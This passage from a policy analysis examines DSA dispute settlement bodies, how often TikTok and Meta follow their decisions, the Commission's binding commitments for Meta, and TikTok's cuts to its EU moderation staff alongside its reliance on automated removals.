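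The process can work when a platform cooperates. TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, then sent the Centre the post, which did not attack anyone from a protected group. TikTok later confirmed it had followed the Centre's decision. But the Centre does not receive consistent information about what platforms do after its decisions, so it cannot say how often they follow them.

User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, does track the results. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that platforms handled the disputed content as User Rights recommended in 64.9 percent of cases in 2025. The rate was close to 90 percent for TikTok and about 13 percent for Meta's platforms. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform. Users got what they wanted in 69 percent of cases against TikTok and in fewer than 7 percent against Meta.

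Some authors work for User Rights and the others for Tremau, which sells moderation software, so both organisations benefit if platforms take the system more seriously. The figures cover posts as well as accounts. Even so, the large gap between TikTok and Meta suggests that the value of a favourable decision depends heavily on the platform.

Making default decisions binding would give platforms a strong reason to send evidence, but it would also help some people who deserved their bans. The Centre agreed with the platform in 65 percent of the suspensions it reviewed. If that share held for all 5,000 disputes and platforms still sent nothing, binding decisions would restore about 3,250 accounts whose owners had broken the rules. Scammers might file disputes hoping that nobody would reply. Charging platforms a higher fee for each unanswered request would avoid this problem, though a large company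 might pay the fee rather than reply.

An early second look by the platform may help users more. User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform before deciding a case. Of its completed cases, 35.8 percent ended at that stage because the platform corrected its decision. Appeals Centre Europe now gives users a similar option. This could spare them much of the wait for a decision, which averaged 65 days in the year to March 2026.

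The Centre received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026 and has recently more than doubled its review team. It overturned 74 percent of the decisions it could review, up from 59 percent. The mix of cases also changed, so the increase does not show that platforms became less accurate. From April, fraud and scams were the largest category of eligible disputes, and the Centre had already been overturning 80 percent of decisions to leave suspected scams online.

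The Commission has meanwhile tried to make it easier to complain to Meta itself. On 30 November 2026 it made Meta's promises about its systems for reporting illegal content and challenging its decisions legally binding, and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The Brussels Times (2026) reports in *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* that users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Ströbele Romero (2026) argues in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that these changes do not solve the problem of unjustified bans.

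### Fewer moderators at TikTok

Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok had 6,354 people moderating content in the EU in the first half of 2024. By the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, 41 percent fewer, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). Most of the reduction came before the second half of 2025, and TikTok has since added 64 moderators.

Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them by software without human review. People were involved in the other 6 million or so removals, roughly 1,640 per moderator. Moderators could have spent half an hour on each if they had done nothing else, but they also have to review posts they leave online, reports from users and appeals.

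None of these reports shows whether the cuts led to more mistakes. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6 percent for the second half of 2025, but the EU's standard reports began only with that period, after most of the cuts. The company might have replaced moderators with equally accurate software, or accepted more errors to save money.

Future cuts should be easier to study, because a company rarely reduces its staff equally in every language. If TikTok halved its Polish-language team but kept its Dutch-language one, and mistakes then rose only in Polish, the cut would be the likely cause. The standard reports are already meant to include both the number of moderators and the accuracy of the software in each language. But TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat gave their accuracy figures by country, so researchers cannot match them properly with the staff numbers. Belgium's figure, for example, covers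 both French and Dutch speakers, although different moderators may read their posts.

Small languages would be a good place to start studying how the number of moderators affects mistakes. In 2024 TikTok had six moderators for Estonian and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish, although it said it covered at least one official language of every EU country. Hughes links many moderation failures partly to limited language expertise. Losing two of the six Estonian moderators would cut the team by a third, and a resulting rise in mistakes should be easier to notice than in English or French.
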